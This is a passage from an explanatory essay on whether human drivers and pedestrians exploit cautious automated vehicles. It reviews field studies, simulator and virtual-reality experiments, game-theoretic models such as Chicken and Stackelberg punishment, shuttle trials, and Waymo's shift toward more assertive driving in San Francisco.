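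In the two seconds after a cut-in, the AV typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for other cars. Both figures amount to very gentle braking. A car that keeps a longer headway also has to slow more to restore it, even when the other driver hasn't cut in aggressively.

Two results also suggest that the search did not always measure what it was meant to. For lane changes in front of the AV, the median smallest distance was 12.1 metres, but the smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the gap at the moment of entry, which was typically 7.58 metres. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely more than the search's half-second minimum, while the example that the paper presents as representative took 2.5 seconds. Such errors may affect both groups equally, but they are a reason not to rely on a difference of two metres until somebody measures it again.

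An AV's driving style may matter more than the fact that it is automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* compares cars from Waymo and Lyft at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. At each moment, the researchers calculated which of two cars would reach the point where their paths meet first if both held their speed. With Lyft's cars, human drivers quite often went first even though the AV had been on course to arrive before them. This was less common with Waymo's cars, which drove more like people. The paper concludes that people tend to take advantage of Lyft's more cautious driving.

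The study's other measures suggest that the Lyft cars often gave way without much pressure. When a human driver went first, the follower needed this much braking on average to stop before the shared point:

| Car that went second | Crossing paths | Merging paths |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft AV | 0.65 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² |
| Human driver, Lyft recordings | 0.61 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |
| Waymo AV | 0.39 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
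| Human driver, Waymo recordings | 0.53 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |

The Lyft cars needed about as much braking as human drivers, and the Waymo cars needed less. The Lyft cars reached the shared point more than seven seconds after the first car had left it, while human drivers in the same recordings took less than five. Someone who goes ahead of a car that hesitates this long may be taking advantage of a pause the car was already making. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Lyft's recordings all come from Palo Alto and Waymo's come from six cities.

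### Following an automated car

Researchers have studied how drivers follow AVs more often than how they enter gaps in front of them, and the results on following conflict. In a US field test with nine drivers, Rahmati and colleagues found shorter headways behind an AV. Reddy and colleagues report that two studies of Waymo's recordings disagree, with Wen and colleagues finding shorter time headways behind AVs and Chunxi and colleagues finding longer ones. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Jiao and colleagues argue that shorter headways may reflect differences between drivers and the way AVs collect data rather than a change in behaviour.

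Drivers' trust in AVs may explain some of the conflicting findings. Soni and colleagues describe a field test by Zhao and colleagues with ten drivers in China. Those who trusted AVs followed them more closely, sceptics stayed further back, and those with no strong view kept the same distance. In a mixed group, these changes can cancel out, leaving no average difference even if most drivers have changed how they drive. This could be why the men near Rozenburg split evenly, although that study did not group them by trust when it compared headways.

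Following closely is weak evidence of exploitation in any case, because the driver behind is the one who has to brake.

### Exploitation or an accurate sense of risk?

Drivers who accept smaller gaps in front of AVs may have judged correctly that AVs react faster. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when someone pulls out and blocks the road *T* seconds ahead of it. If the car starts braking after *r* seconds, the steady braking it needs to stop in time is

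braking = *v* / (2(*T* − *r*))

If a driver pulls out 4 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. An AV that reacts in 0.5 seconds can brake equally gently with a 3-second gap, so a driver who leaves it one second less doesn't make it brake any harder. With a 2-second gap, the AV has to brake at 4.7 m/s², and the driver gains time at the expense of the AV's passengers. These reaction times are invented, and real braking would be gentler because a car that pulls out normally keeps moving. Even so, the comparison shows that accepting a smaller gap can simply be an adjustment to the AV's faster reactions, and that it becomes exploitation when the AV has to brake harder than a human driver normally would.

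A driver can therefore judge an AV accurately and still exploit it, since the driver may cut it off because it will stop. The test is whether the AV has to yield more than a human driver would in the same place, and the recordings provide little evidence that it does. The typical AV in the cut-in study slowed only slightly more than other cars, and the Waymo cars at stop signs needed less braking than human drivers did. But medians and averages could hide a minority of drivers who do push in, and neither study compared the hardest braking after cut-ins at the same sites.

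In the simulator and field experiments, by contrast, the supposed AV drove like every other car, so any adjustment drivers made for it was mistaken. In the study by Trende and colleagues, participants under time pressure accepted more gaps in front of the supposed AV because of what the researchers had told them, although it was no better at stopping than the other cars. That they did so under time pressure does not prove that they meant to exploit it. People take more risks when they have more to gain, so a mistaken belief that the AV is safer could affect their choices only when they are in a hurry.

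A belief that is accurate for one AV can also be wrong for another. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* warns that drivers who meet AVs from several companies may form inconsistent expectations and respond badly. A driver who has learned from a quick-reacting AV that a 3-second gap is enough may leave the same gap in front of one that reacts as slowly as a person. In the example above, the slower AV would have to brake at 4.7 m/s², even though the driver had not meant to take advantage of it.

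## Do pedestrians cross more boldly in front of automated cars?

Although pedestrians risk more than drivers do if an AV fails to stop, they also benefit more from knowing that it will. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the urban planning researcher Millard-Ball predicted that people in cities full of AVs would cross the street more or less wherever they liked.

### Why a car that always stops changes the game

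Millard-Ball writes that on most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. Few drivers would hit someone on purpose, but any driver might be drunk or distracted, and the pedestrian usually can't tell. On the earlier estimate, saving three seconds justifies a risk of only a few in a million, and drivers are not that reliable. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, cite a Swedish study in which drivers gave way to pedestrians at zebra crossings only 5% of the time.

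Custom also reinforces this fear. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them another reason to wait.

When software replaces the driver, the car is never drunk or distracted and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can count on it to stop. The best way to win at Chicken is to be known as somebody who will never swerve, and an AV has the opposite reputation. Game theorists would say that it has made a commitment to yield, meaning that the other party can see and believe that it is bound to do so. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball modelled the same crosswalk with a human driver and with a self-driving car, and the pedestrian yielded to the human driver but went ahead of the self-driving car.

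The predicted result is slow traffic wherever many people walk. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's comparison with driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". A rough calculation shows how much the delay depends on the number of pedestrians. Suppose they reach a crosswalk at random and never wait, and a car needs 4 seconds without anyone stepping out to get through. If *r* pedestrians arrive per second, the car's average wait in seconds is

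(e^(4*r*) − 1)/*r* − 4

| Pedestrians arriving | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| One every 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| One every 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 9 seconds |
| One every second | 50 seconds |
| Two every second | 25 minutes |

Real pedestrians bunch together and sometimes wave a car through, so real waits would be shorter. But the delay grows from trivial on a quiet street to overwhelming on a crowded one, so a trial in a quiet place could easily miss the problem.

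Scientific American describes three ways Millard-Ball thinks cities could develop. Pedestrians might take over the centre, with cars dropping people at its edge. Cities might instead protect traffic with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians would still wait for a human driver, which would make the trip quicker.

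*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) is a theoretical paper that uses game theory to analyse yielding at crosswalks. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that he wanted to step in front of an automated vehicle but always saw them a bit too late.

### A small chance of not stopping

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models the encounter as a multi-step game called sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along a row of squares. Each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Neither can swerve, signal or stop. Each turn of delay carries a small penalty, and a collision carries a large one for both. The researchers solve the game by working backwards from the crossing point, valuing each position by the positions that could follow it.

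In a simplified version with invented numbers, the car and the pedestrian start level, and the penalty is 1 for losing a turn and 100 for a crash. If one chooses to go fast and the other slow, the fast one crosses first without a penalty and the slow one loses a turn. If both choose the same speed, they stay level and must choose again, and if both went slow, each also loses a turn. If they are still level after the last turn, they crash.

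With one turn left, let *p* be the chance that the other party goes fast. Going fast costs 100*p* on average, and going slow costs *p* + 101(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.505, and either choice then costs 50.5. With two turns left, staying level costs 50.5 instead of 100, and the same sum gives an expected cost of 25.75. Repeating this for earlier turns gives the following chances:

| Turns left | Chance that each goes fast this turn | Chance of a crash from here |
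|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 25% |
| 5 | 57% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.4% |

From ten turns away, the car and the pedestrian each cross first in 49.8% of encounters, and they crash in the remaining 0.4%. If the car always slowed down, the pedestrian would go fast every time. The car makes progress only because the pedestrian can't be sure that it will yield. Camara and Fox describe the small chance of a collision as a credible threat. They also find that the party with more to lose from a crash yields more often, and that party would usually be the pedestrian.

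The model's crash rate shouldn't be taken literally. In the example, even if a crash were infinitely bad, one would happen in about one in a thousand encounters, because two parties choosing randomly between two speeds pick the same one ten times in a row about that often. Real people who are equally close to the point where their paths cross can look at each other, and one of them can stop. Fox and colleagues limit their result to cases where position is the only signal.

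A car's ability to stop also weakens the threat that it will hit someone. In a 2021 editorial, Paul Hansen discusses one developer's idea of making the car lurch "safely" at people who block it, and replies that pedestrians would soon learn the threat was idle. Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and note that a court might treat such a death as premeditated. They would rather have the car do something milder more often, such as coming close enough to make people uncomfortable.

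*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compares four game-theoretic models and concludes that drivers and pedestrians do not behave in line with the Nash equilibrium. That would be a bigger problem for sequential Chicken, which depends on both parties randomising in the right proportions, than for Millard-Ball's argument, which depends only on pedestrians noticing that the cars always stop.

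### Crossing in virtual reality

Camara, Cosar and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure how people weigh lost time against a collision. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, they had 18 university staff and students play sequential Chicken in pairs on a grid marked on the floor, walking one or two squares at a time. Under the values that best fit the players' moves, a collision was, oddly, only as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn. Camara and Fox think this was because the laboratory was safe and people treated the task as a competition.

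*Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) used virtual reality. Participants walked across a road while a car controlled by a game-theoretic model approached from 40 metres away. The car could slow down but not stop.

| Setting | People | Car's lowest speed | Pedestrian crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 11 | 15 km/h | 6 of 55 times (11%) |
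| Street, with the car's settings varied | 9 | 15 km/h | 12 of 130 times (9%) |
| Park path, with a smaller vehicle | 6 | 4 km/h | 30 of 88 times (34%) |

On the street, most people slowed down as soon as they saw the car and let it pass. People crossed first about three times as often in the park as on the street, which Camara and colleagues attribute to the car's lower speed. That is plausible, but the vehicle and the surroundings also differed, and only six people took part.

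The researchers did not tell participants that the car was automated, so these experiments tested how people respond when a car visibly gives way, not how they respond to knowing that it is automated. In the first experiment, the few who crossed ahead of the car usually did so after the first trials, once they had a feel for how it drove. Six crossings are too few to establish that people learned to push in, but this pattern is what we would expect from Millard-Ball's argument. The participants also had no reason to hurry, unlike the drivers who took more gaps in front of AVs in the study by Trende and colleagues.

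Camara and colleagues cite two other virtual-reality experiments, both by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, that did vary the type of vehicle. The first suggested that an AV's appearance may affect whether people cross. The second found no difference between vehicle types, although people crossed more often at a zebra crossing and when the gaps between vehicles were large.

### Cars with a hidden driver

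Researchers can also study how pedestrians react on real streets by hiding the driver of an ordinary car. Madigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues in which the driver wore a costume that looked like a car seat. Pedestrians said they had seen nobody at the wheel, yet most interacted smoothly with the car as long as it behaved predictably.

Lagström and Lundgren hid the real steering wheel on the passenger's side so the person in the driver's seat could read a newspaper. Pedestrians were less willing to cross when the car slowed down but the apparent driver was not paying attention. Clamann and colleagues told people that an approaching car was automated and varied the information on a display at its front. Most people still based their decision on the car's distance and speed.

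According to Madigan and colleagues, none of these experiments made pedestrians bolder, and the newspaper made them more cautious. But a slowing car with an inattentive driver reassures only pedestrians who know that software is driving, while others see a driver who might run them over. The experiments therefore test how people react to a strange sight, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned what to expect.

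### Driverless shuttles

Several European towns have run small driverless shuttle buses among pedestrians for months at a time. Madigan and colleagues analysed 22 hours of video from shuttles in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. They counted an interaction when somebody came within about 5 metres of a shuttle while in its path, or changed course or stopped because of it.

| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
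|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |

In five more cases, a pedestrian or cyclist "tested" the shuttle by stepping into its path or by leaving it at the last moment.

Pedestrians often crossed ahead of the shuttle, but the figures do not show that they were being bold. In Trikala, they did so more often than expected at zebra crossings and intersections, where people normally cross, and the study did not compare the shuttle with ordinary buses. They also stopped for the shuttle more often than expected at zebra crossings, even though they had priority there.

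Camara and colleagues later cited the same shuttle trials as evidence for the opposite view. They write that some pedestrians seemed to learn within days that the shuttles would stop, and then stepped in front of them on purpose about once every three hours. But Madigan and colleagues' own count comes to less than once every four hours, and their recordings began about four months after the shuttles started running, too late to show anyone learning in the first few days.

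The most detailed study is *Interact or counteract?* (De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues, 2022), which used video of two automated shuttles at five places along a 1.2-kilometre waterfront route in Oslo between May and November 2019. The shuttles had a steward on board and a top speed of 18 km/h. In areas shared with pedestrians, the shuttles met people face to face about 200 times. The pedestrians moved out of the way in more than 90% of these encounters, but the shuttle still had to slow down or stop in about 40%, often because people were slow to react. When a shuttle came up behind pedestrians, they moved aside in 45 of 53 cases.

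The researchers classed only 21 of several thousand interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other road users as ignorant or aggressive. They found very little sign that behaviour changed over the months, although 21 cases were too few to show a trend in aggression.

These results look bad for Millard-Ball's prediction, but the Oslo shuttles did not meet its main condition, because they did not reliably stop.

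| Failed to give way to a pedestrian at the crossing | Shuttle | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 20 of 78 (26%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Cruise terminal | half of 32 (50%) | 41 of 82 (50%) |

The differences between shuttles and drivers were not statistically significant. A pedestrian who assumed the shuttle would stop would have been wrong at least a quarter of the time. The shuttles were also so slow that pedestrians had little to gain by getting in front of one.

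Other trials did find people taking advantage of automated shuttles. Pokorny and colleagues studied 83 encounters at a Norwegian T-junction and saw some road users misuse the shuttles' defensive driving, according to De Ceunynck and colleagues. On a university campus in Linköping, Sweden, Pelikan saw shuttles brake suddenly throughout the trial when cars and cyclists overtook and pulled in ahead of them. The Linköping cases involve drivers and cyclists, who can get past a shuttle and continue on their way.

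Robotaxis would be a better test than any of these shuttles because they drive at normal speeds, have no steward on board and can steer around people. Waymo's concern about cars that are too passive fits Millard-Ball's prediction, but it is not data on how pedestrians behave.

### Blocking a car on purpose

Some of the behaviour in the shuttle studies has little to do with crossing the road. In Oslo, people deliberately stepped in front of the shuttle, cyclists rode straight at it and swerved late, and someone circled it on an electric scooter. The operator told the researchers that, for a time, one cyclist passed so close almost every day that the shuttle had to stop. None of these people saved time by doing this, and they may have been curious, amused or annoyed.

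Obstruction can also be a form of protest. In San Francisco in 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. They wanted the cars off the streets, so more assertive driving would presumably not have satisfied them.

The pedestrian Millard-Ball describes steps in front of the car to save time, and would wait if it seemed likely to keep going. Someone who wants to obstruct the car might find a more assertive car a better target. Counting both as "bullying", a word that Madigan and colleagues trace to worries at Mercedes and Volvo, makes it harder to tell whether ordinary crossing has changed. It could also lead engineers to respond to vandalism by making cars more assertive, which would mostly affect people on their way to work.

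### How sure does a pedestrian have to be?

A pedestrian may believe that AVs always stop for people they detect, yet doubt that a particular AV has detected them. Camara and Fox offer a way to work out when that doubt matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 metres to stop. A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and in that time the car would cover 35 metres without braking. If the car is more than 35 metres away, the person can cross even if it doesn't brake. If it is closer than 21 metres, it can't stop in time. The pedestrian depends on the car to brake only when it is between those distances, a stretch it covers in one second at 50 km/h.

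Within that zone, a small doubt is enough to hold people back. If a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, a one-in-100,000 chance that the software has missed the pedestrian is equivalent to losing 10 seconds, which is more than most people would save by not waiting. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball's paper also says that while AVs are still being introduced, people may not know which cars are automated, and may wait until they are sure that a car has seen them.

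A pedestrian can wait for a sign that the car will yield and still go first, though. They can stand at the kerb, or put one foot in the road, and cross once the car begins to slow, with almost no risk. Doubt should therefore make people cross a little later rather than less often, and a clearer signal should make them quicker. Camara and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study by Chang and colleagues in which a car with "eyes" helped people decide faster and feel safer, because they knew that it had detected them.

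### Law, habit and experience

Fines for jaywalking can discourage people from crossing in the middle of a block, but at a crosswalk the law is already on the pedestrian's side, and fear of the driver holds people back. If AVs remove that fear, many of the extra crossings will be ones that pedestrians were always entitled to make. These pedestrians are not exploiting the car if judged by right of way, even if its passengers have a slower trip, but they are if judged by custom on a street where people on foot have always waited. Guerra (2024), in *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars*, expects some people to jaywalk more and suggests that cities can make encounters safer with street designs that already work.

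Some people in Trikala stopped at zebra crossings for an automated vehicle that should have stopped for them, probably out of habit. Habits formed among human drivers may last for years while people still drive most cars, because waiting is safer for anyone who can't tell which cars are automated. The habits could fade much faster in a district where nearly every car is automated.

In all these studies, people's experience with automated vehicles is the hardest thing to judge. The hidden-driver experiments relied on surprise, and the virtual-reality sessions gave each person only a few crossings. The shuttles ran for months, but the cameras did not track individual passers-by. The busiest shared area in Oslo attracted many tourists, who may have met a shuttle only once. A group of regular users could have grown bolder without changing the totals.

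Interviews from the same Norwegian project give some reason to suspect this. De Ceunynck and colleagues report that cyclists in Oslo described a tendency to become less considerate towards the shuttles over time. Pedestrians there did not, and neither did cyclists or pedestrians in Kongsberg, the project's other site. The Oslo route was one of the busiest for cycling into the city centre, so its cyclists probably met the shuttles most often and lost the most time behind them.

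## What happens when each side adapts to the other?

In the payoff table for the merge, the best response to a car that always goes is to yield, for a payoff of 1 instead of −20. The best response to a car that always yields is to go, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Either way, the party that goes first gets 3.

A car therefore benefits from convincing drivers that it will go, because they can then do no better than yield. Their yielding does not restrain an aggressive car and can make aggression more rewarding. If drivers learn that the car is aggressive and start to yield 99% of the time instead of 95%, its average payoff from going rises from 1.85 to 2.77.

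Software makes it easy for a car to commit to a strategy. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out that each version of a car's software fixes how often the car stops and how often it proceeds, while the people who meet it can change their behaviour from one encounter to the next. They treat this as the leader–follower game described earlier, which is usually called a Stackelberg game.

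It is harder for an AV to commit to going first if people know it will brake for anyone. As in Millard-Ball's argument about pedestrians, such a car is in effect committed to yielding, whether or not its engineers intended that.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses data on both kinds of commitment, from an experiment in which fifty licensed drivers from New York City went through a four-way intersection in virtual reality. An AV matched each driver's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. In some trials it always yielded, in some it never yielded, and in some it copied how human drivers had behaved towards each other at an intersection.

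| AV's policy | Driver went first when the AV had right of way | Driver went first when the driver had right of way | Driver went first when right of way was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Copies human drivers | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

With the AV that never yielded, drivers who had right of way still went second in 70 of 74 trials. With the AV that always yielded, most drivers went first even when it wasn't their turn, but about a quarter of the time they waited so long that the AV went first.

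These counts are weak evidence about motive, because the AV's own rule largely determined who went first. They do show that an AV can take other people's turns and that people will let it.

Drivers can also adapt by taking less care. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models a manufacturer that decides how careful its AVs will be and drivers who respond. As the AVs become more careful, the drivers become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the model, crash rates are lower when either AVs or human-driven vehicles dominate the traffic than when the two are more evenly mixed. These results come from a numerical example with chosen costs, so they show only that less careful driving could partly offset the safety benefit of more careful AVs, without showing that this has happened on real roads.

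### How repetition changes the game

A driver who expects to meet the same car again has to consider future encounters as well as the present gap. According to the folk theorem in game theory, if two players keep meeting and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can last, as long as each player does better than the worst outcome the other could force on them. Each keeps to the pattern because the other would punish a departure from it.

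In the merge game, a hostile opponent could hold a player to a payoff of 1/8, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Taking turns gives each side 2 on average, so the threat of this punishment can sustain it. But the threat can also sustain a pattern in which the car always goes, because the driver still gets 1, which is more than 1/8. The theorem shows that a fair arrangement can last, but people and cars may not settle on one.

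Suppose a driver and an AV take turns, but the AV brakes if the driver pushes in on its turn. By pushing in, the driver gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. The driver's own next turn would normally be worth 3, but the driver loses all of that if the AV holds them up for long enough. The driver then does better to wait if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the two will meet again and the AV will recognise the driver.

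For two vehicles in a large city, the chance is much lower than that. If it is 1%, the driver's loss from the punishment has to be at least 200 to offset a gain of 2. A loss of 200 is ten times the loss assigned to a crash.

Recognition is also one-sided. Drivers who can recognise a company's cars by their appearance can expect them all to behave alike, because they run the same software. The company's cars meet far more people, most of them only occasionally, and would have to identify each person to respond to that person's record. Changing how the cars treat everybody is much easier for the company.

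### Punishing drivers on a one-lane bridge

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a car does remember. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play an online game in which the participant's car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. On each turn, a car could move forward, stay still or move back. In every round, one car started noticeably closer to the bridge, which gave it right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them.

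Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to get across, so waiting and being blocked both reduced their pay.

For the 18 people in the control group, the car was always cautious. It waited when the participant had right of way. When the car had right of way, it started to cross but backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if a participant forced the car to back off and finished first, or blocked the car until the round ended after 26 seconds.

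With the other 37 participants, the car behaved in the same way until a participant bullied it. In the next round, it drove to the bridge and crossed so slowly that the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. If the participant then respected right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. The researchers compared the rest:

| | Cautious car | Car that punished |
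|---|---|---|
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment (p = 0.0016). This is good evidence that the punishing car discouraged repeated bullying in the game. Still, more than half of those it punished tried again. Some may have needed a second attempt to connect the punishment with their bullying, and in the last round they had no later punishment to fear. The comparison hides some of the effect because it groups together everyone who bullied twice or more, and most people in the punished group stopped after a few rounds.

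In a survey afterwards, 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, and 91% said the same of the car's. In the punished group, the figures were 73% and 85%. The control figures can't both come from 18 people, so the survey percentages may contain an error. If they are roughly right, many people who took advantage of the cautious car knew that it was unfair, and punishment changed drivers' behaviour without making the car seem much less fair.

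#### How the car chose its punishment

Blocking the bridge for the whole round would have hurt the participant most, but the car would never have got across either. Cooper and colleagues wanted a punishment that cost the car as little as possible. They call the solution a Stackelberg punishment:

choose π to maximise V_car(π, M(π)), provided that V_person(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

The symbols are:

- π, the car's policy;
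- M(π), the person's best response to that policy;
- V_car and V_person, what each can expect to earn;
- θ, the most that the person is allowed to earn.

To solve this, the researchers used a simplified game in which each car had four possible positions and made ten decisions. With θ at 2 cents, the best policy was to drive onto the bridge, block it for 18 seconds and then finish crossing.

If the limit θ is removed, the formula gives the policy that simply earns the car the most. That policy is to bully. In the simplified game, crossing first was worth about 12 cents and crossing second about 10. A person who faces a car that always takes the bridge does best to wait, so a car that maximises its own earnings takes the bridge every time, including the rounds in which the person started closer. (The paper also associates yielding with a θ of 12 cents or more, but under its own formula a looser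 limit can never make the car accept less.)

The researchers wrote the right-of-way rules into the car's cooperative mode by hand and used optimisation only to work out the punishment, so the courtesy in the experiment did not come from maximising the car's reward.

#### What the horn may have contributed

Unlike the cautious car, the punishing car also honked, both while someone was bullying it and throughout the round in which it retaliated. Cooper and colleagues added the horn because people otherwise did not understand why the car behaved as it did, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the horn's effect from that of the punishment. Comments in the survey suggest that the effect came from the punishment. One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

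Evidence from other games suggests that signals can greatly increase cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by Anwar and Georgalos, players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. With a partner that would never cooperate again after a defection, cooperating earns more on average than defecting if the chance of another round is above (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35%. The actual chance was much higher, yet people cooperated only about half the time unless they could chat first. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation.

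The prospect of future encounters was the same with and without the chat, so it can't explain the difference. People also had to understand what kind of partner they faced. A horn is much cruder than a chat, but participants could have inferred from it that the slow round was a response to what they had done. An experiment with four groups, one for each combination of horn and punishment, would show how much each contributed.

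The bridge also made punishment far easier than it would be in traffic. Each participant met the same car 20 times in a row, and nobody was waiting behind either of them. On a real road, a car that crawled across a bridge to punish one aggressive driver would also delay everyone else in the queue, and the aggressive driver would probably have left by then.

### Learning to get around an insistent car

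People can also adapt to a car that manipulates their behaviour, and the table leaves out some of their options. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* describes an experiment in which 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an AV 36 times, in highway, intersection and roundabout scenes. The AV used a planner of the kind Sadigh and colleagues developed, which has a fixed model of how drivers respond. Its reward rose when the person slowed down and fell if the cars collided.

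At first, people tended to give way. By the last encounters, online participants chose to pass the AV significantly more often, and simulator participants got significantly further along the road. The simulator participants had practised without AVs until they consistently reached expert scores, so greater skill with the controls is unlikely to explain the change.

The human road users had learned what the AV would do and planned around it. On a highway, for example, a driver who expects the AV to move into the left lane can pass it on the right, or speed up to close the gap before the AV can enter it. The merge table overstates how much an aggressive car can gain from people who have such alternatives, because the only responses it includes to a car that always goes are yielding and crashing.

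This is weaker evidence about ordinary merging than it first appears. The AV was meant to slow people down, so they could defeat it by passing it. An AV that only needs a place in the lane may lose nothing when somebody overtakes it.

#### When it pays to be unpredictable

The same researchers then tried making a robot harder to predict. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. With the standard planner, the drone backed up whenever a person came within a fixed distance. In the other version, the distance varied, so people could not tell when the drone would back up. Each person encountered each version 25 times.

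The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up than the predictable one. People appeared to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but that trend was not statistically significant. The difference in backing up also depends partly on the drone's own rule, because a drone that sometimes waits until a person is very close will back up less in those encounters even if the person does nothing differently.

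*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* went further, with a planner that expects people to adapt. It models the driver's current strategy (such as driving defensively or aggressively), how that strategy shifts in response to the AV, and how the pattern of shifts changes with experience. Twenty people each drove 180 short trials in a simulator, split equally among this planner, the standard one, and the standard one with random variation added to its movements.

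All three AVs influenced people at the start, but by the end only the one that modelled adaptation still slowed them down on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection than the other two. Participants found this AV harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

People's adaptation may therefore not be enough to keep aggressive AVs in check, because a planner can also adapt and keep its advantage by making itself hard to predict. But each trial involved one AV and one person, and most of the 20 participants were young men who had played racing games. The paper doesn't show how well the method would work with several people at once, let alone with the thousands of drivers a fleet meets.

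Karabag and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, people judge an AV by how often it has stopped for them before, and the AV does worse while they are still learning its policy. This loss shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of encounters, and is smaller when the AV behaves more consistently. After 25 encounters with a car that stops at random half the time, a pedestrian's estimate is still typically off by about 10 percentage points, whereas one encounter is enough if the car always stops. In their driving simulation with human participants, the AV did better with less random policies.

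The two findings are compatible because they involve different predictions. An AV benefits when people can tell that it will go, because they get out of its way, but it loses when they can tell that it will yield, as they could with the drone that always reversed at the same distance. Rewarding a planner only for its own progress therefore gives it an incentive to show when the AV will go and hide when it will yield, although other road users would rather know both.

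### From cautious to assertive: Waymo's retuning

Waymo's cars in San Francisco show how a company can change the way its vehicles drive across a whole city at once. In June 2025, SFist (2025) summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report about robotaxis that began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost left the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing more assertive behaviour to shorten passengers' journeys. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, Margines said the company had expected a trade-off between following every traffic law and finishing trips in a reasonable time, but had not found one.

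Margines also argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because the car does what people expect of other drivers. This kind of assertiveness differs from that of the unpredictable drone. If an AV goes on its turn and otherwise waits, people can learn its policy without being able to exploit it.

By December 2025, Waymo's Chris Ludwick had told Bindley that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change, because the city is so busy. Ludwick said the cars would now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. In an interview for WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that a Waymo that reaches a stop sign first is now more likely to go first, and that the company denies deliberately programming its cars to bend the rules.

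These statements are good evidence that Waymo made its cars more assertive on purpose, but weaker evidence that it did so because people were exploiting cautious cars. It was the reporter, Bindley, who compared the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of. Ludwick talked about busy streets and cars that disrupt traffic. A car can disrupt traffic by hesitating at a delivery truck, even if nobody has ever cut in front of it.

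#### What anyone has measured

Most of what the public knows about the new driving style comes from anecdotes. Bindley describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Judged by right of way, the Waymo took someone else's turn. A man who had just walked past the front of another Waymo on a crosswalk was startled when it began accelerating, though it did not delay him. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, which broke a rule but did not depend on anyone giving way.

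Other anecdotes suggest the opposite. In May 2026, several months after Waymo announced its more confident driving style, readers who wrote to Axios for *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles.

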